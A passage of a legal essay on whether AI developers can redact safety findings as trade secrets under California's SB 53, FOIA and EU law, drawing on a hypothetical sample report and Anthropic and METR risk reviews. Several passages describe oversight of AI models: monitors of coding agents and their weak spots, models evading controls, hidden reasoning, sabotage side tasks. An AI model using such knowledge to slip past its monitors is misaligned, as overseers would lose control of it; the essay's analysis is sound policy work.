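Graves and Katyal would say that an employer usually can't claim facts about its workers' injuries as trade secrets. They compare these facts to the salary that a person types into a website. The website didn't create that information for competitive purposes, and storing it doesn't make it the website's trade secret. In the same way, an employer doesn't own the facts about injuries just because the injuries happened at work.

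That reasoning fits line 6 better than line 1. The agent's intrusion happened to another company, which may know as much about it as the developer does. Line 1 exists only because the developer designed a test and paid for it. (The developer may have run the test for safety and not to compete, but the Uniform Act doesn't make protection depend on why somebody produced the information.)

The injury cases are more useful as a warning that a company can easily find a competitive use for almost any fact. A developer could claim that line 1 would let rivals guess how much biology was in the model's training data, and from that how the company chooses its data generally. That may be true, but many different training recipes could produce a model that helps novices with biology, and a court should ask what a rival would do differently after reading line 1.

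### The case for the developers

Developers' strongest textual argument rests on the word "disclosure". Under the federal definition, the people whose ignorance matters are those who can obtain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of the information. A rival that learned line 1 could advertise it, present itself as the safer choice and win over frightened customers. It would profit from disclosing the finding without using it in a product. Since the definition lists disclosure separately from use, the developer can argue that Congress meant to cover this kind of profit.

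The definition also doesn't say "competitors". A customer who learned about the danger could demand a lower price, and an investor could bet against the company's shares. Both would obtain economic value from the information. Dickinson proposes describing the requirement as an "economic advantage" over competitors who could use the information, and blames the drafting of the statutes for misleading courts. The proposal is good, but it also suggests that the statutory wording alone doesn't settle the matter.

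The developers' reading would cover too much. Newspapers make money by publishing scandals, so every unpublished scandal would have value to someone who could disclose it. A company's bribes or falsified test results would meet the value requirement as long as a rival could win business by exposing them. A more ordinary explanation of "disclosure" is that it covers someone who steals a chemical process, has no factory, and profits by selling the process to a company that has one. Even then, the information is valuable because a business can use it.

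California's mention of "the public" helps developers if it means that the public's ignorance is enough. But the definition goes on to "other persons who can obtain economic value", and the word "other" suggests a narrower meaning, in which the public matters only as one group of people who could obtain such value. Customers arguably could, since knowing about a danger helps them choose a product and negotiate its price, so a developer's findings might still qualify under the narrower meaning.

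The better answer is that counting this value would undermine SB 53. If a finding became a trade secret whenever its publication would frighten customers, developers could withhold the alarming results that the act exists to bring out and disclose only the reassuring ones. A court has good reason to avoid that outcome, and because SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret", it has room to read the term more narrowly.

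The wording of European law is more favorable to developers. The directive requires commercial value but doesn't specify who must be unaware of the information, and secrecy that keeps customers from leaving has commercial value in the everyday sense. The broad wording of recital 14 also helps developers, but only if a court accepts that they have a legitimate interest in keeping buyers unaware of the danger.

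Developers also have an argument from incentives. Buccafusco and colleagues quote a 1965 appeals court decision, in which the court warned that without protection for research results, "private investment in such activities will be inhibited". A company that has to publish every alarming result might run fewer tests or less probing ones. This is a real concern in designing a disclosure law, but a weaker argument for trade secret protection, because the company is afraid of what its research will show rather than of a competitor copying it.

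The developers' best argument doesn't depend on any of this. A finding can have both kinds of value at once, and the definitions don't require competitive value to be the larger part. The legal threshold is low, so even a small amount can meet it. Suppose disclosing the scores in line 2 would cost the developer $100 million in lost customers and save a rival $1 million in research. Even if the $100 million doesn't count, the $1 million could be enough to make the scores a trade secret. A bad motive for secrecy doesn't change that, because motive isn't part of the definitions.

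So even if *Monsanto* and Hrdy are right about which value counts, the developer only has to identify some competitive value elsewhere in the same information. The argument against trade secret status is strongest for findings with almost no competitive value.

### Telling only the rivals, or only the public

To separate the two kinds of value, suppose the developer tells line 1 to all its rivals, and they make binding promises not to repeat it or hint at it to customers. The rivals now know that this model gives novices substantial help and crosses the company's danger threshold. Customers hear nothing and keep paying, and no legislator asks questions, so the developer has probably lost very little.

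Now suppose that customers, journalists and officials all learn line 1 but the rivals don't. Customers still leave, and some of them sign up with the rivals. The developer suffers nearly the whole loss it feared even though its rivals still don't know line 1, so their ignorance was not what made the secret valuable.

The training schedule in line 5 gives the opposite result. Rivals who know it can move their own releases forward, even if they never tell anyone. Customers who know it may postpone a purchase for a few months, but most would have little use for it. Line 2 falls between these cases, because customers might react to the 71% while rivals study the jump from 38%.

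The promise of silence removes the developer's argument that a rival could profit by spreading the news. Without the promise, the developer might well lose customers after telling its rivals, but only once those customers had heard the news. A court that reads "disclosure" broadly would consider the rival's opportunity to tell them enough, and the thought experiment can't prove that court wrong. It shows only that such value depends on whether the public finds out.

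Silent rivals might also find a use for line 1. A company that knows its competitor's product has a weakness can invest in a version without it and have that version ready when customers begin to care. This would be ordinary competitive value, which footnote 15 wouldn't exclude. The information is worth more, and the developer's claim is stronger, if only one model has the weakness, because a rival then learns something it could use in its planning. If several leading models give novices similar help, a rival will already know most of this from its own tests.

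A developer that wants to redact line 1 should therefore have to say what a rival could do with it without making it public. The developer's spending on the tests wouldn't answer that. Dickinson is right that development costs are poor evidence of an advantage over competitors, since expensive research can produce a result that no competitor needs.

### Whether courts can apply the distinction

Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that any of this will keep harmful secrets out of trade secret law. The three requirements of secrecy, reasonable precautions and economic value measure what they call private value, the information's worth to its owner. Policymakers ought to care about its value to society, which can differ greatly. A drilling company's secret mix of chemicals that extracts gas more efficiently than anyone else's would pass every part of the definition even if it also poisoned the groundwater.

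They also doubt that Hrdy's narrower idea of economic value would help much. The line between reputational and commercial harm is hard to draw and easy to manipulate, since a company can always say that its hiring or salary figures affect its ability to compete for workers. The same kind of information may be competitively important, embarrassing or both, depending on its contents, and a court may not know which until someone reveals it.

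Buccafusco and colleagues cite Microsoft's attempt to treat information about workforce diversity as a trade secret. In a 2018 ruling in *Moussouris v. Microsoft*, a federal court in Washington State found the company's argument "very persuasive" for its diversity strategies and "less persuasive" for the raw numbers. Many people suspected that Microsoft just didn't want the public to see how low the numbers were. The case supports Buccafusco and colleagues to the extent that a company could make a respectable argument for secrecy on an embarrassing subject. But the court distinguished the plans a rival might copy from the figures that mainly reflected badly on the company, which is close to the difference between line 8 and line 1.

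Buccafusco and colleagues also raise a deeper problem, the "information paradox" in their title. They imagine a music service with a secret algorithm for choosing songs. Secrecy rewards a useful invention if the algorithm only matches songs to moods, but the public ought to know if it also cheats independent artists. Nobody can tell which is true without studying the algorithm, and if outsiders study it openly, it is no longer secret. A judge or an agency could study it in private, but Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that courts and agencies have the resources to do this often or well.

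In her reply to a draft of the article, Hrdy argued that trade secret law is part of the solution. Because the law protects information that a company shares in confidence, a regulator can examine an algorithm privately and publish only the conclusion that the algorithm is biased. In her view, that conclusion isn't a trade secret, and the public doesn't need the rest. If regulators lack the money to examine algorithms properly, she sees that as a political failure, not a fault in trade secret law.

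The drug Vioxx is a hard case for that answer. As Buccafusco and colleagues recount, several years before withdrawing the drug, Merck gave the Food and Drug Administration data that signalled heart risks. Independent researchers could not get that data. Hrdy's rule would have let the agency announce that the drug was dangerous, but only after its own staff had reached that conclusion. It would not have helped an outside scientist who might have reached it sooner.

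For line 1, though, most of the paradox disappears. The developer has already done the analysis, and the sentence it wants to redact states the harm. A judge who reads that sentence in private can see that it describes a danger without understanding the model. The judge can then consider what a rival would gain from it, which may be hard to determine but doesn't require anyone to repeat the research.

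Line 4 is different. The developer has concluded that the risk from internal use is moderate, and that conclusion may be wrong. Any mistake will be in the reasons, perhaps in an assumption about how quickly staff would notice a model evading its controls. Those reasons may also describe the monitoring system in enough detail to help a competitor. An official who publishes only the word "moderate" protects those details but leaves outside experts unable to find any mistake.

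## Information that is confidential without being a trade secret

A developer that fails to show that line 1 is a trade secret may still be able to lawfully keep it from the public. Public-records law lets officials withhold other kinds of business information, and AI safety laws allow secrecy where disclosure would be dangerous. People easily confuse these grounds with trade secrecy, partly because statutes often list them in the same sentence.

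### Exemption 4 and the narrow trade secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person. Lawyers usually call this second category confidential commercial information.

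FOIA doesn't apply to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a finding sent there can end up in a federal agency's files. California law allows the office and the state's attorney general to pass incident reports to the federal government after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports' exemption from California's public-records act doesn't bind federal agencies. If line 6 reached a federal agency, a reporter could request it under FOIA, and the agency would need a ground under federal law to refuse.

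Until 1983, courts treated almost any information that gave a competitive advantage as a trade secret under Exemption 4, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act. That changed with *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, which Fortunato (1984) analyses in *FDA Disclosure of Safety and Efficacy Data*. A public interest group had asked the Food and Drug Administration for records from clinical studies of lenses implanted in the eye, and the agency refused. A trial judge applied the 1939 Restatement definition and found that much of the material was a trade secret.

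The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that definition for FOIA cases. It required a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that someone uses to make a product and that relates directly to the productive process. The safety data's relationship to that process was "tangential at best", a phrase quoted in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. The judges reasoned in part that if every competitively useful fact were a trade secret, Congress would not have needed the second category.

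The same court applied the narrow definition to airbags in 2001, holding that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they described the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. Lines 1 and 2 of the sample report look similar because they describe what a finished model can do. The engineering fix in line 8 would probably qualify, and the training schedule in line 5 might too, because it is a plan for making a model. The test questions in line 3 are harder to classify. They measure the model and don't necessarily help to build it, but the Department of Justice's guide mentions courts that protected compliance testing for a catheter and the raw material used in a testing process.

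A court might use this definition for SB 53, which leaves "trade secret" undefined, because SB 53 and FOIA are both disclosure laws and the D.C. Circuit thought the Restatement's definition conflicted with FOIA's purpose. The FDA had taken the opposite view in 1974, seeing no reason to use different definitions for commercial damages and public records. A developer could repeat this argument and add that the narrow definition is tolerable in FOIA only because the second category protects what it leaves out. SB 53's redaction rule has no such category, which may show that California's legislators wanted more disclosure or that they expected "trade secret" to have its usual broad meaning. A court still seems more likely to choose the general definition in the Civil Code, but the attorney general could reasonably argue for the narrower one from *Public Citizen*.

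The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for a decision on whether the lens data fell into the second category, so the public interest group didn't automatically get the data. Fortunato thought such data might fall into that category because its release could cause competitive harm.

### What "confidential" means

Under the test in *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), business information counted as confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause "substantial harm" to the owner's competitive position. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

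Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. Witnesses said that grocery chains use models of shoppers' behaviour to choose new locations, and that the models work much better with a rival's actual sales than with estimates. The trial judge accepted that releasing the figures could do some competitive harm but didn't think the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release them.

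The justices reversed. FOIA doesn't define "confidential", so they used its ordinary meaning in 1966, when Congress passed the act, which was "private" or "secret". Information qualifies only if its owner customarily keeps it private. The justices left open whether the government must also have promised to keep it secret, because the department had long promised retailers that it would. Department of Justice training slides advise agencies to consider both conditions while the law remains uncertain.

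The change helps a developer that wants to hide something embarrassing, because the developer doesn't have to show that the information has any value. It therefore doesn't matter whether trade secret law protects value that comes from the public's ignorance. The developer could truthfully say that it keeps incidents like line 6 private, even if its only reason is to avoid bad publicity.

But a developer's past disclosures can weaken its claim to confidentiality. If it had published its biological-weapons scores with each earlier model, it could hardly argue that it customarily keeps such scores private, and withholding the latest and worst score would look like an exception to its custom.

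### What "commercial" means

Since *Argus Leader*, the word "commercial" has become a more important limit. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in 2025, the news organization that had earlier sought workplace injury records requested reports in which federal contractors counted their workers by job category, sex and race. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected to their release.

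The judges held that information is commercial if someone makes it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. One of the contractors, Allied Universal, sells hours of work by security guards, so the department argued that the number of guards revealed how much the company could sell. The judges found the connection too indirect because sales also depend on schedules and work locations, and profits depend on wages and overheads, none of which were in the reports. They upheld the order to release the reports.

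The trial judge had reached the same result by requiring commercial value, but the appeals court rejected that requirement. It also said that information isn't commercial merely because disclosing it would have commercial repercussions. So a developer can't bring line 1 within Exemption 4 just by showing that disclosure would drive customers away.

The developer would have a better argument from the court's list of commercial information, which includes records of a product's health and safety experience, an example from *Public Citizen*. Lines 1 and 2 would probably fit that description for a model the company sells. Line 4 is less certain because it concerns a model that the company's own staff use. The risk may eventually affect what the company sells, but the number of guards may too, so that effect may not be enough to make line 4 commercial.

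A 1987 D.C. Circuit decision could help with line 4. According to the Department of Justice, the panel treated safety reports from a nonprofit institute of nuclear power operators as commercial, partly because disclosure could affect the fortunes of its member utilities. The full court later vacated the decision on other grounds. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough on their own to make information commercial, which weakens this argument.

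### Danger as a reason for secrecy

A finding that is worthless to competitors can still be useful to an attacker, who may learn from it what a model can do, as in line 1, or where a developer's defences fail, as in line 7. The California Legislature listed the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security as grounds for redaction alongside trade secrets, so a developer relying on one of those three grounds doesn't have to show that the information has economic value.

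The cybersecurity ground covers only "the frontier developer's cybersecurity". If the flaw in line 7 also exists in software that hospitals use, the danger to the hospitals would have to fall under public safety or national security.

Any redaction must also be "necessary to protect" the interest the developer names. The developer can easily show this for the weapon-related questions in line 3. For line 1, the developer could say that would-be attackers would learn from the sentence which model to try. But once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can ask it for help, and the sentence doesn't include any way to get past the model's filters. The sentence also serves as a warning to people who prepare defenses against biological attacks. A court could reasonably find that the developer should publish line 1 and redact any details that would help someone carry out an attack.

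Danger is also the official reason the public can't obtain the reports that developers send to the state. California's constitution requires legislators who limit access to official records to explain what interest the limit protects and why it needs protection. In section 6 of SB 53, they wrote that publishing incident reports, internal-use assessments or employees' reports could endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident. They didn't mention trade secrets, so a developer can't treat the exemption as evidence that the legislators considered line 4 a trade secret.

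The exemption is much broader than the reason for it, since it covers even harmless reports and has no end date. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. The provision on passing reports to other parts of government mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not internal-use summaries.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

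In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Because of the danger, they restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

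VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Rivals could have learned from this work too, so the difference in danger explains the different treatment better than commercial advantage does.

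This did not test SB 53's redaction rule, because the models were unreleased and so no transparency report was due. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also fits poorly, because when a person uses a model's mathematical discovery to read other people's messages, the person, not the model, carries out the attack.

Exemption 4 would be a poor fit for an agency that wanted to withhold the findings. They are facts about mathematics, and under the Ninth Circuit's test they would be commercial only if someone produced them for sale or if they described a sale. FOIA's separate exemption for classified defence material would fit them better if the government classified them.

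Withholding the details made the threat harder for outsiders to assess. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no affected algorithm and didn't say whether the weaknesses extend to the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but in another, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is some way off, but outsiders can't check whether it is. They do know that weaknesses exist and how to respond, because the companies and the government urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses don't affect.

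### Why the ground matters

Suppose a developer publishes an account of the incident under SB 53 and redacts line 7, which describes the flaw in its monitoring software. If it claims the line is a trade secret, it has to identify an advantage that rivals would gain, and the claim fails if they already know about the flaw. If it claims that disclosure would be dangerous, the rivals' knowledge may not matter, because a flaw that every developer knows about could still be new to an attacker. The developer can't redact line 7 as confidential commercial information, because SB 53 doesn't allow redaction on that ground, but a federal agency could use that ground to redact its own copy.

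The grounds also expire at different times. The FDA took the view in 1974 that drug data stops being a trade secret when it no longer gives a competitive advantage, as Fortunato notes. Commercial information can remain confidential for as long as its owner keeps it private, even if it becomes worthless. A security claim over line 7 should end when every user of the software has fixed the flaw, although a description of the flaw might still help a rival design better monitoring.

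The danger from the cryptographic findings should shrink as organizations change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. Secrecy could lose its purpose earlier if someone else finds the same weaknesses, and the companies acknowledge that other countries also have research labs.

The owner of a trade secret can give it up by publishing it or by letting the government release it. A federal agency also has a say over the confidential commercial information in its files, because Exemption 4 permits it to withhold the record but doesn't require it to. A company that objects can sue to stop the release. Its lawyers would probably cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority. Despite its name, the act covers more than trade secrets, including a company's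 operations, "style of work" and confidential statistical data, according to the training slides *Exemption 4* (2024). Fortunato explains that an agency can get this authority by issuing a valid regulation that allows disclosure.

Publishing a finding can endanger other people even if the developer consents. SB 53 says that a developer "may" redact for safety, which leaves the first decision to the company, though the government can also pressure the company. VandeHei writes that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, and compares its role to "a secret regulatory regime". If the developer agreed to let California publish line 7, it would give up any trade secret in that line, but the Office of Emergency Services would still have to omit the flaw from its yearly report if including it would compromise public safety.

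## Evaluation results and risk assessments

A developer arguing that a finding of danger has competitive value might start with the rule on negative information, meaning knowledge of what doesn't work. The Uniform Act's drafters commented that long and expensive research proving that a process fails could be very valuable to a competitor. If a chemical company spends two years on a catalyst that turns out to be useless, a rival that learns this can avoid spending two years on the same work.

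Bad news isn't necessarily negative information, though. Line 1 of the sample report is unwelcome, but it records something the model *can* do. A rival that reads it also still has to test its own model, whereas a catalyst that fails in one factory will fail in every other.

A closer example of negative information about AI would be a finding that a model scored 71% even after the developer removed virology papers from its training data. A rival planning the same filter could skip it and spend the money elsewhere, so the finding has a reasonable claim to be a trade secret. The definition of a trade secret makes no exception for findings that other people need, even though other developers and health officials would badly want this one because somebody may be relying on such a filter.

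Developers disclose some of their failures. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* said that when the company tried to train misaligned models (models with goals their developer doesn't want) for research, small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle misalignment. That result is reassuring, so publishing it probably did the company little harm. But Anthropic also admitted that its employees' review of commands written by its coding agent seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. A rival that relies on the same kind of review could learn from that finding without paying for the research.

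### A crossed threshold

A rival would need to know what the threshold means to make much use of line 1, and each company writes its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company's threshold for new kinds of weapons used the same phrase until 2026, when Anthropic changed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August risk report said that its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Whether a model crosses a threshold can therefore depend on which version of the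 policy is in force.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had become difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A rival reading line 1 therefore learns that one company judged its model dangerous by its own definition, but not what data or training produced the dangerous ability.

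The developer's best reply is that knowing something is possible can be valuable. If no earlier model had given novices this much help, rivals would learn from line 1 that a model can, and they might spend more on biology as a result. This argument is close to Hattingh's suggestion that an achieved capability could itself be a trade secret.

The reply works for the first developer to cross such a threshold, with a model that no outsider has tried. But the state laws require the transparency report by the time of release, and from that day rivals can test the model themselves. Their own biologists could probably get a fair idea of the model's knowledge by asking it questions for a few days, without running a controlled study with novices, although its filters might limit what they learn.

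Anthropic already publishes something very similar to line 1. Its February report lists its models and notes which are strong enough to need "ASL-3" protections, the stricter safeguards the company applies to models that could give meaningful help with the threats it worries about most. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 need them, and Haiku 4.5 doesn't. "Could give meaningful help" is a weaker claim than "gives substantial help", but a competitor would learn much the same from either.

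For a released model, line 1 is probably not a trade secret. The developer could still win by showing that its model was the first to have the ability, that rivals couldn't easily confirm this by using the model, and that they would change their research plans if they knew. Few developers are likely to prove all three for a product already on sale.

### Exact scores

Line 2 is more useful to a rival, but less useful than its precise numbers make it seem. The test is private, so a rival can't compare the 71% with its own models' results. If the test were public, the rival could run it on the released model and wouldn't need line 2. But only line 2 lets the rival compare this score with the previous model's 38% on the same test. A rival that knows both release dates can use that comparison to estimate how fast the developer is improving at this task.

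Outsiders already make such estimates. In August, Anthropic published scores for a model it calls Model 2, which it uses internally and has no plans to release. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. These results led thezvi to guess that Anthropic had built the model for internal work and deliberately left out many general skills.

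A competitor would find that guess interesting and might act on it, but it is still only a guess. The index score has wide error bars, and thezvi could think of other good reasons for keeping Model 2 in-house, including danger and the worry that a release would speed up everyone else.

Nobody can tell from an evaluation score of 71% which data to buy or which training method to try. The performance test data in *Comet*, which a developer's lawyer would cite, were different because they helped engineers choose components.

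Rivals might learn which stage of training to copy if line 2 gave a score for each stage. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then on narrower examples, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Suppose line 2 listed scores of 40% after the first stage, 42% after the second, and 71% after six weeks of reinforcement learning on laboratory planning. A rival would know to copy the third stage. It would also know that the second stage did almost nothing for this ability, which is negative information of the kind the Uniform Act's drafters had in mind. This version of line 2 should qualify as a trade secret if the developer has kept it secret.

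Anthropic reported that scores on two tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fell during the training of Opus 4.6, calling the drops "unexplained modest regressions". In its February report, it repeated that remark without saying how far the scores fell or at which stage of training.

The company drew a similar line in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It published test results showing how capable Claude Opus 4 was, but redacted its estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind the model, so rivals couldn't see what it had taken to achieve that performance. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so the figure reflects better methods as well as more chips. The nonprofit evaluator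 METR read the unredacted text and judged this redaction appropriate in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### What developers already publish

Anthropic's February report contains a close real counterpart to line 2. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a private set of AI research tasks. This was above the company's "rule-out threshold" of 0.6, the score below which it could be confident that a model didn't match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic published both numbers. Despite the score, it concluded that the model wasn't at that level, partly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

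Outsiders can dispute this sort of evidence because Anthropic publishes it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns a separate report on the same model, objects that a small survey of employees wouldn't reliably catch worrying new abilities.

Developers also publish results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks in its abstract. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also publish system cards or similar documents, in varying detail. A company that advertises a leap in general ability can't easily argue that disclosing a leap on one biology test would reveal its research, since rivals could infer much the same about its progress from either.

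Anthropic's practice of publishing its private scores is evidence about the value of such scores. If one frontier developer keeps publishing them, another should have to explain why rivals could do more with its scores than with Anthropic's. But the practice doesn't settle the legal question, because publishing one score doesn't disclose the next, and a company doesn't lose a secret when a competitor publishes its own. Anthropic's practice may also not be typical. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's August account of failures in its own safeguards.

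Line 2 is a closer case than line 1. The legal threshold is low, and a court could find that a rival would pay something to know how quickly the developer is improving. But for a model already on sale, the percentages alone look too ambiguous to be worth much. The developer would need testimony that a rival would have made a specific decision differently after seeing them.

### Models that outsiders can't test

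Once a model is public, outsiders can learn a good deal about it without the developer's help. METR had already estimated the "time horizon" of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, on its own software tasks. A time horizon is roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR also drew on other people's research, including a study of Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business. Anthropic had run the same simulation itself and found mildly worrying behaviour that its main alignment tests hadn't led it to expect. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

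None of this is possible for Model 2, because outsiders can't simply buy access to it and Anthropic hasn't run it through its full set of pre-release tests. If the model in the sample report were like Model 2, rivals couldn't confirm line 1 by asking it questions, and they might not already know that the ability exists. Lines 1 and 2 would then both have a much stronger claim to be trade secrets.

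The trade secret claim is therefore strongest where the public depends most on the developer's word. This matters less than it could in California, because developers there don't have to publish findings about a model used only inside the company. Trade secret status would matter if an employee leaked the findings or a later law required developers to publish them. Anthropic voluntarily published its scores for Model 2, which at least shows that a company can discuss an internal model publicly without going out of business.

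### A risk rating and its reasons

Line 4 contains one conclusion, that the risk from internal use is moderate, followed by "the reasons given", which could fill a hundred pages in a real document. The conclusion alone is of little use to a rival, and Anthropic routinely publishes conclusions like it. In February, its ratings for four kinds of catastrophic risk ranged from "very low" to low "with substantial uncertainty". In its April report on Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

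A "moderate" rating doesn't reliably show how heavily a developer relies on a powerful unreleased model. A developer might argue that it does, because a company that barely used its model would face little risk, but weak monitoring or a cautious author could lead to the same rating. Anthropic has also described its reliance much more directly, with facts that would interest a competitor far more than a risk rating. The Next Web reports that in August the company disclosed that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and that its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

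A rating alone is also of limited use to the public. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, it wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating and that it was allowing for uncertainty after recent incidents. Senior people at the company had argued for each rating. Readers who see only the rating can't tell whether the evidence changed or the company became more cautious.

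Many reasons can be separated from the business facts that support them. Suppose the reasons for line 4 include a claim that staff would notice within a day if a model evaded its controls, followed by a description of the software that would alert them. The developer can publish the claim without the description, and experts can still dispute it. Similarly, Anthropic disclosed in February that, for more than 90% of its employees, an AI supervisor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produces. The supervisor flags about 10,000 cases a week, and after automatic filtering a researcher reads about 20 of the transcripts. In one test it caught 91% of 187 invented attacks. A rival could learn from these figures, but it would still have to build its own supervisor.

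In August, Anthropic described specific weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. This safety reason would apply even if every competitor already knew about the weaknesses.

Some reasons for a risk finding are harder to separate from trade secrets. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because its training and capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.5, which had behaved well in wide use. To check that argument, a reader has to know how the training changed, which rivals also want to know. Anthropic gave METR some of this information privately. Using it along with its own tests, METR concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that the older model's behaviour couldn't provide strong reassurance about the new one. Someone with only the published report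 couldn't have checked the argument this way.

The rating in line 4 isn't a trade secret, and most of the safety reasoning behind it probably isn't either, but the details of training and monitoring in that reasoning often will be. Where an argument depends on such a detail, the developer may be entitled to redact the one fact that an outside expert would need to check it.

### What Anthropic has redacted

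In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed passages that would make misuse more likely, as well as commercially sensitive details whose benefit to the public was too small to justify revealing them. The redactions covered how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how those models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research.

METR found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance, because disclosure would plausibly help competitors and do little for safety or transparency. It considered only two material to its assessment: the effective compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public version describing what it had shared on these points. Readers could then see that the argument depended on an effective compute estimate, though they still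 couldn't check it.

The 2026 report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also reported that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property.

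SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets but doesn't mention commercially sensitive information, so the difference between the two could matter. METR wasn't making a legal finding, and a commercially sensitive passage may well be a trade secret. But a developer defending such a redaction in court would need to show more than sensitivity. Showing that the redaction struck a "reasonable balance" between the company's interests and transparency, one of METR's criteria, wouldn't be enough either, because neither the act nor the definition of a trade secret calls for that balancing.

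The redaction labels also give little detail. In the February risk report, several footnotes state only that Anthropic removed some content "for intellectual property protection". One of these is in a discussion of whether Claude might sabotage research at other AI developers. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix, including its title, for public safety. The section containing the 0.613 score has no marked redactions. These reports are voluntary, and Anthropic addresses its statutory duties in separate documents. If it used the same footnotes in an SB 53 report, the attorney general could reasonably complain that they don't describe the character of what was removed.

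METR's reviews also suggest that the main gap is information left out of reports entirely, rather than redactions. The redacted passages about Opus 4.6 had little influence on METR's conclusions, but answers that Anthropic gave privately and never put in the report changed several of METR's criticisms. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that a published test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performs worse than the published score. Readers can see that a passage is redacted and ask about it, but the public wouldn't have known to ask about this score if METR hadn't reported the problem.

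The 2025 review better shows what confidential access can do. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This supports Hrdy's view that a trusted outsider can examine secrets privately and still improve what the public learns.

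METR had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed its text before publication, though METR reports that the company changed nothing. METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates and was able to interview only one employee. It at first restricted the material to a small team, which would help Anthropic show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Anthropic, however, made the redacted text available to its technical employees generally. The Uniform Act's drafters mention limiting access to people who need to know, so a rival could question whether all of those employees needed access.

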